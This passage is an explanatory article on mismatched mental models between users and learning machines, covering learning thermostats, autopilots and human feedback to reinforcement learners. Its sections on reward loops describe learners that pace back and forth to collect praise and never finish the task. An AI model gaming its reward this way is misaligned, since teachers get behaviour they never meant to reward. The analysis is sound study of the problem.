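# Mismatched mental models between people and machines that learn from them

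## Two models that can be wrong: the user's of the machine and the machine's of the user

Many machines change their behaviour in response to the people who use them. A robot arm can take over a task after someone has guided it through the motions, a recommender shifts towards what its users watch, and some thermostats build a heating schedule from the settings a household chooses. This is useful because most people can show what they want from a machine, or object when it goes wrong, but few can write it down exactly. The result depends on the user's assumptions about how the machine learns and on the assumptions about how users act that its designers have built into it. If either set is false, the machine may learn something the user never meant to teach.

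In this field, the *learner* is the automated system that changes, and the *teacher* is the person whose behaviour it learns from. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, an overview by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, counts a person as a teacher whether or not she intends to teach. A *teaching signal* is anything the learner updates on. The common signals the overview lists include demonstrations, corrections, evaluative feedback (a verdict of good or bad that does not show what to do instead) and rankings, the simplest of which is a preference comparison, the choice of the better of two behaviours. Each of these gives the learner incomplete information. A demonstration covers only the situations that came up in it. When someone compares two uncomfortable gaits of a powered exoskeleton, her choice shows which one she prefers but not that both are uncomfortable.

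A machine can also learn about its user from ordinary use. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even what people "leak" unintentionally as evidence of what they want. Someone who pushes a robot away or switches it off in a panic reveals something about what she wants, and so does someone who lines up the shoes by the front door.

A *mental model* is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which she uses to predict it and to decide how to act on it. The term came into computing from cognitive psychology. In *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a conference workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain that researchers now use the term loosely and measure mental models by methods as different as interviews, prediction tests and free drawing, which makes their results hard to compare. They give the example of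 a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to skip) and so sends confidential data to an outside company.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, repeats a distinction that Kulesza and colleagues drew for recommenders between a functional model of how one could use a system and a structural model of how it works. A functional model is enough for most appliances. The user of a machine that learns also needs at least a little of the structural model, because her actions change how the machine behaves later.

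A *mismatch* is a difference between one side's model of the other and how the other actually works. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) distinguishes a teacher's mental model from her intention, the goal behind a particular act of teaching. Participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by laying out three tokens at a time, and were asked to type what they were trying to convey. The robot never received the typed words. In one example, the teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors" and lays out a blue circle, a red circle and a yellow square. These have three colours but only two shapes, so the robot learns the rule about colours and nothing about shapes. Her intention was right for the puzzle, but if she expected those tokens to convey it, she was wrong about what the robot would learn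 from them.

### From a signal to a belief about what someone wants

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car whose reward falls as the journey gets longer. They then ask how anyone would write the equation for safe driving, especially when an aggressive driver and a defensive one would want different equations. Many learners therefore try to infer the reward function from the user. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and some learners imitate the user's policy directly instead of inferring a reward function. The *dynamics* are the way the world responds to actions, such as what a car on ice does when the driver brakes.

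To get from behaviour to a reward function, a learner needs some assumption that connects what people want with what they do. Jeon and colleagues show that a wide range of existing methods fit a single one. It treats every signal as a choice from a set of options, pairs each option with some behaviour of the robot, and supposes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In symbols:

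P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If one of two options is worth one point more than the other, a person with β = 0 picks it half the time, one with β = 1 about 73% of the time and one with β = 3 about 95%. When a robot shows two motions on a screen and asks which is better, the options are explicit. When a person presses the off switch, the designer has to specify what the options were. The person could have let the robot carry on, so pressing the switch counts as preferring that the robot stop there rather than finish what it was doing. Nobody observes these options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that if the designer gets them wrong, the robot may infer the wrong reward.

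The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds between two explanations of what the person wants. It multiplies the current odds by the ratio of how probable her choice would be under each explanation. The result becomes the starting odds for the next observation. In this literature, a learner's "belief" is usually no more than a stored set of probabilities for such explanations.

### The loop

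Teaching is a feedback loop. The user has a goal and a mental model of the learner, and she uses that model to pick the signal she expects will bring the learner closer to the goal. The learner interprets the signal using its own assumption about how users choose signals, updates its estimate of what she wants, and changes its behaviour accordingly. She watches the new behaviour, revises her model and picks another signal.

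*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) provides some recent evidence on how people would teach a robot if nothing constrained them. In the study, 34 people watched videos of two robots in the early, middle and late stages of training, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After each video, they described how they would help the robot to learn. Their 204 answers tended to start with something in the robot's behaviour ("it is overshooting a lot currently"), then move to a target, such as more precise movement, and only then to a signal. The signals were mostly the familiar ones, but people also wanted to state facts to the robot, and they sometimes chose to hold back, to let it practise alone or to see whether it had really learned. Many also left the teacher's role and proposed fitting a sensor or removing some of the vases. The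 sample is small, one investigator did the main coding, and the participants could not intervene, so the study shows how people plan to teach but not what they do once a robot responds. Deliberate silence still illustrates how a signal can be missed, since a learner that updates only on explicit feedback cannot register it.

The user gets much less information back from the machine than she might suppose. Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and observe that watching the robot closes only part of it. In their example, a person demonstrates how to fit one leg of a chair. The robot may have learned how chair legs attach, or it may have memorised one movement at one spot. It will do the same thing on the first leg either way, so the teacher can't tell which it has learned until it tries the next leg. The machine's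 model of the user is usually crude too. According to Baraka and colleagues, current algorithms often treat teachers as static, reliable sources of information, but real teachers change their strategy, get tired and lose patience.

### Three errors that people run together

When teaching goes wrong, "the user misunderstood the machine" can describe at least three different mistakes, one of which is not the user's.

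A user may hold a **false belief about the learner**. In the study by Hilpert and colleagues, some participants wanted to teach a cleaning robot by stating facts. One would "give it the ability to map the room", and the researchers took such answers as a sign that people assume the robot has an internal model of the world to which facts can be added. The robot ran on tabular Q-learning, which keeps a score for each action in each situation and has nowhere to store a stated fact. A user can also understand the mechanism perfectly and still be wrong about the learner. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) models a teacher who knows exactly how the robot updates after every example but doesn't know its initial beliefs or which features of the situation it uses.

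The teacher may also misjudge how much the machine has learned. In a card-sorting task from *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), the teacher conveys a rule, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other, by placing cards one at a time. In the paper's model, a teacher drawn to typical examples keeps placing red and blue cards and neglects the cards that would show the rule isn't about shape. She can easily conclude that the learner has the rule when several other rules still fit everything it has seen.

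A user may instead have a **false belief about the world**, which doesn't require any view of the learner. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the observation that people have simplified and sometimes wrong ideas of dynamics. They tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so a driver may brake too late on ice. Her actions are poor for the real road but may be close to the best possible for the road she imagines. A learner that assumes she knows the real dynamics will explain the skid by inferring a goal she didn't have. It makes this error only because its model of her doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs about the road.

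The **learner's false assumption about the user**, which the technical literature calls misspecification, can do harm even when the user has made no mistake. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may use the pavement and tries to learn whether it may also cross the grass by watching a person walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who simply pursues the goal, is as likely to cross it as to keep to the pavement, while a *pedagogic* person, who acts to inform the robot, always walks on it.

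Suppose a robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, nobody walks on forbidden grass, and the robot sees someone keep to the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, Bayes' rule puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes a pedagogic person, the chance is zero, because she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A robot that expects a pedagogic person but meets a literal one therefore infers far too much from her route, and a robot that makes the opposite mistake infers too little. Designers turned to learning because they could not specify the goal, and Milli and Dragan worry that they now have to specify the human instead, which may be no easier.

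### Two mornings with a thermostat

In this invented example, a woman wants her kitchen at 20 °C. It is cold when she gets up, so she sets the thermostat to 26 °C because she thinks a higher setting heats the room faster. Researchers have found this belief in real households. Her heating runs at one rate, and the setting only determines when it stops. She leaves for work before the room passes 20 °C, and does the same the next morning.

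The thermostat learns by comparing two explanations. It starts with a probability of 0.9 that she wants 20 and 0.1 that she wants 26. It is built to assume that someone who wants 20 will choose a setting of 26 with probability 0.05, and that someone who wants 26 will choose it with probability 0.9. Each setting of 26 therefore multiplies the odds that she wants 26 by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, which is 18.

| | Odds of "wants 26" to "wants 20" | Belief in "wants 26" |
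|---|---|---|
| Before the first morning | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After one morning | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| After two mornings | 36 to 1 | 97% |

The person and the thermostat each acted sensibly given their model of the other. If a higher setting did heat faster, 26 would be the right choice for someone in a hurry to reach 20. The thermostat's arithmetic is correct, and its figure of 0.05 is plausible, since most people who want 20 presumably set 20.

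The figure may even be accurate. Suppose that one in twenty households that want 20 sets 26 every day, and that households that want 26 are just as consistent. Then the belief of 67% after the first morning is sound, but the second morning ought to add almost nothing, because both settings have the same cause. The thermostat multiplies by 18 again because its model treats a surprising setting as a chance slip, like a misread dial, which would be unlikely to happen twice in a row. Reddy and colleagues note that models of imperfect users typically attribute mistakes to random noise or to some known bias. When a user is consistently mistaken, more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

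All three errors occur in this kitchen. The woman misjudges how the room responds to the setting, which is an error about the world. She also misjudges the learner, because she takes the setting for an instruction about this morning when the thermostat stores it as evidence of what she likes. The thermostat's program, in turn, is wrong about her. Correcting any one of these errors would have been enough to prevent the wrong inference. If she knew how the heating worked, she would set 20. If she knew that the thermostat was keeping a record, she might accept what she thinks would be a slower start and set 20 anyway. A program that allowed for mistaken users would use a figure higher than 0.05; at 0.9, a setting of 26 would leave the odds unchanged.

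The loop may not correct these errors by itself. Suppose that on the third day the thermostat starts heating towards 26 on its own. The user finds the kitchen stuffy and looks for a reason. She might reasonably guess that the thermostat is faulty or that its sensor reads low, but neither guess would prompt her to reconsider the two settings she chose herself.

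## Wrong models of automation, and what changes when it learns

Many people believe that turning a thermostat higher warms a room faster. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) calls this the valve theory, which says that a thermostat works like a tap or an accelerator pedal, and turning it further releases more heat. Under the rival feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace runs at a single rate whenever it is on. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

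Kempton's interviews belong to a body of work from the 1980s and 1990s on how people understand machines whose rules stay fixed. Much of it comes from human factors, the study of how people operate equipment. Researchers studying calculators, control panels and aircraft kept finding people who operated a machine well enough with an incomplete or wrong model, then got into trouble when something happened that the model didn't cover.

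Kempton interviewed 12 people in Michigan in depth about their thermostats. Two described the valve theory in full and at least three more described part of it. He also drew on a Welsh study of 38 new houses, where 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner, and on a survey of 43 American students, where 24% to 46% would turn it up full for that reason, depending on which comparisons the questions brought to mind. From these results he estimated that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The samples are small and the estimate is rough. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found people with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating.

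Kempton also had behavioural records from devices that logged thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one townhouse, somebody changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anyone seemed to be awake. A valve theorist would do this, because on that theory the occupant has to keep the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. But Kempton could not interview that household, and he concedes that its members may have disagreed about the temperature instead.

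### What it helps to know about a device

Since so many people manage with poor models, it isn't obvious that a good one is worth having. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) points out that almost anyone can telephone abroad without knowing how the telephone system works. Kieras and Bovair tested whether a good model is worth having and published the test as a journal article the following year.

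Forty people learned to operate an experimental control panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. The task was to make one particular light flash, and they learned ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them learned by rote. The other half first studied a description, borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel controlled a spaceship's weapon. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the operator chose which accumulator would fire the weapon. This group had to pass a test on the description before starting the same training as everyone else.

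| | With the model | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three later tests | 80% | 67% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

People in the model group spent about 19 minutes on the description and then saved about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so the model did not save time overall during training. It helped later, with accuracy and most of all with finding shortcuts, which nobody had taught them.

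The advantage was also patchy. It was statistically clear in training time for only three of the ten procedures. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so if nothing fired, the weapon itself had to be broken. At least 80% of each group still tried the other accumulator, which was pointless. People with the model were also more likely than those without it to make the mistake of concluding that the device was broken without having pressed the firing button.

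In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten people the same panel and no procedures. Four of the five who knew nothing about its workings took 26 actions on average to make the light flash, by a route that requires five. The five who had studied the description took about seven, almost the minimum for the route they chose. Through trial and error, the group without the description got down to about eight actions per malfunction by their third run through the malfunctions, no more than the other group had needed on its second.

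Kieras concluded in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that knowledge of a device helps when it lets the user work out the exact steps, and that general principles and the overall purpose of the system matter little. By that standard, telling a thermostat's owner that "it learns from you" hardly helps her, because she can't work out from it whether to touch the dial when a guest is cold.

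### Extra presses and cockpit surprises

Norman (1983), in his chapter of *Mental Models*, watched people think aloud as they did arithmetic on pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need it. One person avoided using the calculator's memory for fear of wiping it by accident. The users were reasonably experienced, but most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. Norman concluded that people's models of devices are incomplete, hard to simulate mentally and easily forgotten, and that people confuse them with models of similar devices.

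He did not think the extra presses were foolish. A rule such as "always press CLEAR a few times" works on every calculator, so users don't have to remember what each machine needs. People will accept some extra physical effort to think less. One user told him, "It doesn't hurt to hit it extra."

A wrong mental model is more dangerous in an aircraft. An autopilot has several modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, so dialling in 33 could command a slope of 3.3 degrees or a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The autopilot can also change modes on its own, for example when the aircraft approaches its target altitude. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots in the early 1990s and found that they handled routine tasks well but could lose track of the active mode,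 or fail to predict what it would do, in unusual or urgent situations. Some pilots did not know they had these gaps in their understanding.

Professionals had such gaps even though they had trained on the system and used it every working day. As an explanation, Javaux (2002), in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, points to implicit learning, in which people pick up rules through use without trying to. Suppose a mode engages only if several conditions hold, and one of them nearly always does. The pilot presses the button, the mode engages, and nothing draws her attention to that condition. Even if she once learned it from a manual, it drops out of her working model, leaving the simpler rule that pressing the button engages the mode.

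Experience does little to prevent this. In an invented example where the condition fails once in 500 attempts, a pilot who presses the button 200 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it fail. Each successful press fits the simpler rule and the full one equally well. She may then meet the exception for the first time on a bad approach in poor weather, when she has the least time to think about it.

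### How a wrong model survives

Javaux's pilot keeps her wrong rule because it almost always works, and the valve theory works surprisingly well too. It correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. It also implies that people should turn the heating up in cold weather, which helps in houses where the outlying rooms cool first. Even the idea that a higher setting heats a house faster is partly right. Someone who comes into a cold house still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because her clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold, so briefly overheating the air makes her comfortable sooner.

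The feedback theory can also mislead people. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no saving in turning the heating down at night, because he thought reheating the house would use more fuel than leaving the heating alone. Kempton worried that converting the whole country to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved, because people would lose the obvious reason to turn the heating down at night.

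Evidence against a wrong model can also be hard to find. Someone who sets 26 °C to reach 20 never finds out how long a setting of 20 would have taken. Kempton's clearest valve theorist, whom he calls Bill, even had evidence for his theory, because he remembered that the vents in his childhood home felt hotter at higher settings. They may well have felt hotter, since a furnace runs for longer when it has more heating to do. According to Kempton, people choose the feedback theory of their own accord once they can see how the system operates, but few heating systems make this visible.

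People can treat an exception as a special case and keep their theory. Bill's parents had a furnace that went on and off during the night without anyone touching it, which the valve theory of thermostats could not explain. When questioned, Bill suggested that some thermostats are more sophisticated and regulate themselves. This accounted for his parents' furnace without changing his theory of all other thermostats. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial. Three other people said they had tried repeatedly to talk a spouse out of the valve theory and failed. Kempton thought they failed because they were trying to correct a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that was working satisfactorily for the spouse.

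### What learning adds

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to machines that learn. Sarter and Woods studied trained operators, as much of the classic research does, and Kieras and Bovair made sure that their model group understood the panel before using the controls. People who use a recommender or a thermostat usually have no training. More importantly, none of the devices in these studies changed its rules in response to the person using it. A wrong model of a machine that learns would probably persist for the same reasons, but these experiments did not test that. Learning does, however, remove some of the conditions that limited the harm from wrong models.

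A correct model of a fixed device stays correct. The people who learned the panel by trial and error caught up because it worked the same way on the last attempt as on the first. A learning device, left alone, can do something different at seven o'clock next week than it does this week. The maker may also change how the device learns. A white paper from Nest, which makes a learning thermostat, describes a new way of building schedules that, in the company's own simulations, saved 23.1% on cooling and 19.5% on heating, about six percentage points more than the old method in each case. A household that had worked out how the old method treated its settings would have had to start again.

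Experimenting on a machine that learns also changes the machine. The 26 actions it took to make the light flash left the control panel unchanged, but a learner that updates on such actions would treat them as 26 pieces of evidence about what the person wants, most of them misleading. Similarly, calculator users who press CLEAR four times do no harm, but on a machine that learns from button presses, the extra presses might reinforce something the users didn't mean to teach.

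A machine that learns can also store the user's error. Kempton notes that someone who holds the valve theory will waste energy if she turns the heating up and forgets to turn it down again. With an ordinary thermostat, the waste ends when somebody notices and turns the dial down. A learning thermostat can bring the high setting back the next morning and, as in the kitchen example, count each repetition as further evidence that the user wants it. The delay makes the cause harder to find, because a house that overheats on Thursday may be repeating a setting from three days earlier, and the family has adjusted the dial several times since.

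### Living with a thermostat that learns

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest thermostat. The interviews took place in 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes its owners made to the temperature. A separate function, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving setting when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

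Of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostat, 18 were men and many were software developers, so a general ignorance of technology is unlikely to explain their trouble with it. The researchers could record what owners believed and what the thermostat did, but Nest had not published its algorithm, so they often could not tell whether a belief was false.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable field study of a learning household product in 2025 or 2026. The recent work that Sanchez and colleagues cite is mostly about chatbots and other AI assistants, including a 2025 study of what users know about a chatbot that acts on their behalf.

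Most owners liked the Nest, largely for its looks and because they could control it from a phone. Nine of them said that it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature. Eight said that the learning did not work well. When someone's days are all alike, it makes little difference what she believes about the learning, because almost any method will arrive at the same schedule. Owners who managed the temperature actively had more trouble, and their difficulties show what a user can get wrong about a learner:

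- whether it is learning at all
- which signals it learns from
- how it generalises from them
- how fast it learns
- whose wishes it is learning

**Whether it learns** can be hard for an owner to tell. One owner wrote in his diary that he didn't know whether the Nest had finished learning. Another deleted some temporary changes it had stored, and it then stopped updating his schedule. Nine months later he still didn't know why, though he thought it was probably his own fault. Owners who think the Nest has finished learning when it hasn't have no reason to be careful with the dial. If they think it is still learning when it has stopped, they will wait for an improvement that never comes.

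Auto-Away caused most of the confusion about signals. In one household it kept coming on while people were at home, so they pressed the thermostat to show that they were there. Later it hardly came on at all. The man who managed it suspected that they had taught it to stay off by pressing too often, but months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. Both explanations fit what he had seen. In another home, Auto-Away came on while the owner was working there and let the temperature climb to about 27 °C. He switched the function off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case the thermostat still needed to detect him. This is much like pressing CLEAR several times, but because the thermostat learns, he could not be sure that the extra signals were harmless.

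The strongest complaints were about how the Nest generalised. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat added the change to its daily schedule. He had been content with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of taking it off the wall. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an input as an exception for the program to ignore, but they add that people may not always know, when they turn the dial, that they are making an exception.

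Other owners had overestimated the thermostat's intelligence. They expected it to work out a sensible average, but it repeated their adjustments, even small changes at odd hours. Many had also hoped it would find an efficient schedule, but people tend to adjust a thermostat when they are uncomfortable, so a schedule based on those adjustments will favour comfort over efficiency. One man found that his house stayed warm for longer than if he had set everything by hand.

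The Nest changed its schedule fastest in the first few days, which is also when people play with a new device. One owner adjusted his constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that the schedule it had learned was "all over the map". He erased everything and started again with no more than three changes a day. Another wondered how long the Nest would take to pick up a new pattern, and whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. Anyone who assumes that such a machine needs weeks to learn will experiment when her changes affect the schedule most.

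Finally, the Nest could not identify who had turned the dial, so a visitor's preference went into the same schedule as everyone else's. One man who lived with two other people wanted to know how their combined adjustments would affect the schedule. Another believed that his family set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it before going out, so he wrote the schedule himself to keep the thermostat from learning those habits.

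## Praise, punishment and ratings read as reward

Nest owners taught their thermostats mostly by accident, while trying to be comfortable. Someone who presses a "good" or "bad" button after everything a robot does is teaching on purpose, but a machine can interpret even this simple signal in two ways. It can take "good" to mean that the action was right, or treat it as a reward to collect as often as possible.

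Treating feedback as payment comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things out and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it receives over time. Most such programs discount the future, so that a reward one step away counts for only a fraction γ (gamma) of an immediate one. They score each action like this:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best course from there

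A designer can use a person's feedback as the reward in this formula. The program will then search for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be the behaviour the person was praising.

### A corridor the learner never leaves

Suppose a corridor has two positions, 0 and 1, and then a door. The teacher wants the learner to walk out through the door, which ends the task. She gives +1 for every step forward, including the one through the door, and −0.5 for every step back. Each score is correct as a verdict on that step.

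Now take a reinforcement learner at position 1 with γ = 0.9. If it leaves, it collects 1 and the feedback stops. If it steps back and then forward again, it receives −0.5 and then +1, which is worth 0.9 because it comes a step later. The round trip is therefore worth 0.4. It can repeat this for ever, and each trip counts for 0.81 as much as the one before:

0.4 + (0.81 × 0.4) + (0.81² × 0.4) + … = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

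A learner that treats the signals as reward never leaves, because pacing up and down is worth 2.1 and leaving is worth 1. If it treated the same signals as judgments of its actions, it would conclude that moving forward is right at both positions, and it would leave.

The teacher could break this reward loop by giving a punishment of more than 0.71 for a step back, a reward of more than 2.1 for the door, or a reward of less than 0.77 for the step from 0 to 1, even though that step is as correct as the next one. To find any of these remedies, she would have to think of her feedback as amounts that add up.

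Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for each step along the garden path towards the house. If Fido only wants biscuits, he will walk up and down the path and never go in. A designer can prevent this by making the learner short-sighted. In the corridor, leaving becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ falls below about 0.82. But Ho and colleagues point out that a learner that ignores the future also loses a useful ability to generalise to later actions.

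### How people train a virtual dog

Whether loops matter in practice depends on how people give feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first two experiments on this question, and the 2019 article added five more.

Participants trained a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left, up the side and along the top to a house at the top right, without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers scored the slider from −1 to +1.

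In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible steps, each taken by a different dog. The researchers calculated what a dog would earn by following the path for three steps and returning to the start through the garden. The average was +1.20, so the praise outweighed the punishment. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback containing at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if a dog would find it worthwhile according to the participant's own answers about what dogs prefer.

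People gave feedback in different ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, which rewards a dog for walking back and forth. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when asked what they were supposed to teach, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

A further experiment with 80 people tested whether the slider had confused people by mixing physical rewards with words. Half had a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half had only degrees of scolding and praise. Loops still appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

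Teachers might still remove the loops as the dog improves. To test this, the researchers showed people a single dog whose progress was scripted, and had it walk the six-step loop at the end.

| What the participants had seen | Participants | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps by 24 different dogs | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

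People did cut back their praise, and after a week of perfect behaviour this loop no longer reliably gave the dog a net gain in reward. But they still rewarded the correct steps on the way to the house, and those rewards are the source of the problem with a reward-seeking dog.

The last three experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Each experiment gave 180 participants ten game days to teach one of six programs. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two used the feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that used feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. Simulated teachers that gave reward mainly for entering the house succeeded with every program, so the other four were also able to learn the task.

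The participants kept rewarding the intermediate steps as generously when a dog was exploiting the rewards as when it wasn't. In one of the experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that could plan ahead, which are better at finding loops. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to get to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

These results are consistent, but they come from a narrow setting. The researchers designed the grid to allow loops, the participants could give biscuits at no loss to themselves, and nobody told them that they were dealing with a reinforcement learner. The participants also knew that they were training something, which can change how people behave.

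It is also less certain what the participants believed. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate, but they also note that people who understand reinforcement learning often create reward loops by mistake. A teacher might believe that a dog acts to get biscuits but fail to think six steps ahead. The interactive experiments are some evidence against this explanation, since people kept rewarding their dogs after watching them turn back. Still, nothing on the screen explained why a dog had turned back. The difference matters for correcting the teacher's mental model, because telling her that the dog likes biscuits won't help if she already knows that and can't foresee the loop.

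Using feedback as a message is reasonable, at least between people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, had already questioned the common assumption that people learn from praise and blame in the same way as from any other pleasant or unpleasant outcome.

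### Better than last time

Feedback can also depend on the learner's skill. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for a performance that would disappoint her if an advanced student gave it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles.

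Participants were told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly on its first two runs. On the third run every dog took the same "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green tiles. Whether participants praised or blamed the dog for the first step of that run depended on what it had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave an average of 9.8 to dogs that had been bad, −18.3 to dogs that had been alright and −10.8 to dogs that had been good.

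MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage function*:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner now does in that situation

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always picks the best, the same middle action has an advantage of about −1. The model also explains why praise fades. When the learner reliably takes the best action, that action is no better than the learner's average, so its advantage is zero.

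Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the teacher's feedback to change the policy directly. After each action it makes this update:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the size of the learning step, and f is the teacher's feedback. The term π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying rare actions less often.

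In the simplest case, a single number θ sets the chance of stepping forward to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. If the learner starts there with α = 1, steps forward and receives +1, θ rises to 0.5 and the chance rises to 62%. If it receives −1 instead, the chance falls to 38%. If it receives no feedback, f is 0 and θ stays the same.

In this basic form, feedback affects only the action it follows. The step back in the corridor gets no credit for praise given to later steps, so the learner has no loop to exploit. The version of COACH for real robots instead spreads feedback over a run of recent actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

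The advantage function describes people's feedback only approximately. It predicts feedback near zero for a dog that had been alright and was alright again, because the dog did no better or worse than its own average, but people gave it clearly negative marks. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise for correct steps shrank after a week of perfect runs but did not disappear. People seem to judge a learner against both its own record and the task. Participants made both comparisons when Hilpert and colleagues asked how they would help two robots. One wrote that a robot's aim "has improved a lot", and another that a robot "fails to even touch the box".

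COACH also depends on an assumption about reaction time. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and the wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback arrives roughly 6 to 24 decisions late. COACH credits it to the action a fixed number of steps earlier, which MacGlashan and colleagues set at six. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies the method to deep neural networks, used a delay of one step, just over a second, for its own task and trainers. If a teacher reacts more slowly than the chosen delay, the robot credits her praise to the wrong action, and she has no way of noticing.

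Later work has tried to make COACH rely less on guesses about how people teach. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three kinds of feedback: a reward for each step, a judgement of right or wrong, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour, partly because it ignores the discount factor. They also proved that a modified version converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the teacher is consistent.

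But in the proof for verdicts, a teacher's ideal pupil earns one point per correct step for ever, so the proof does not cover a task like the corridor, which ends as soon as the learner gets it right. With 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, pacing the corridor is worth about 4.7 and leaving is still worth 1. A method that adds up verdicts over time can therefore bring back the loop, even though each verdict is meant only as "right" or "wrong".

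### When the teacher says nothing

COACH makes no change when the trainer is silent. In *A strategy-aware technique for learning behaviors from discrete human feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues treated silence as evidence of whether an action was correct. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others scold mistakes and ignore correct actions. The learner's model of its trainer therefore includes how often she stays silent after correct and after incorrect actions.

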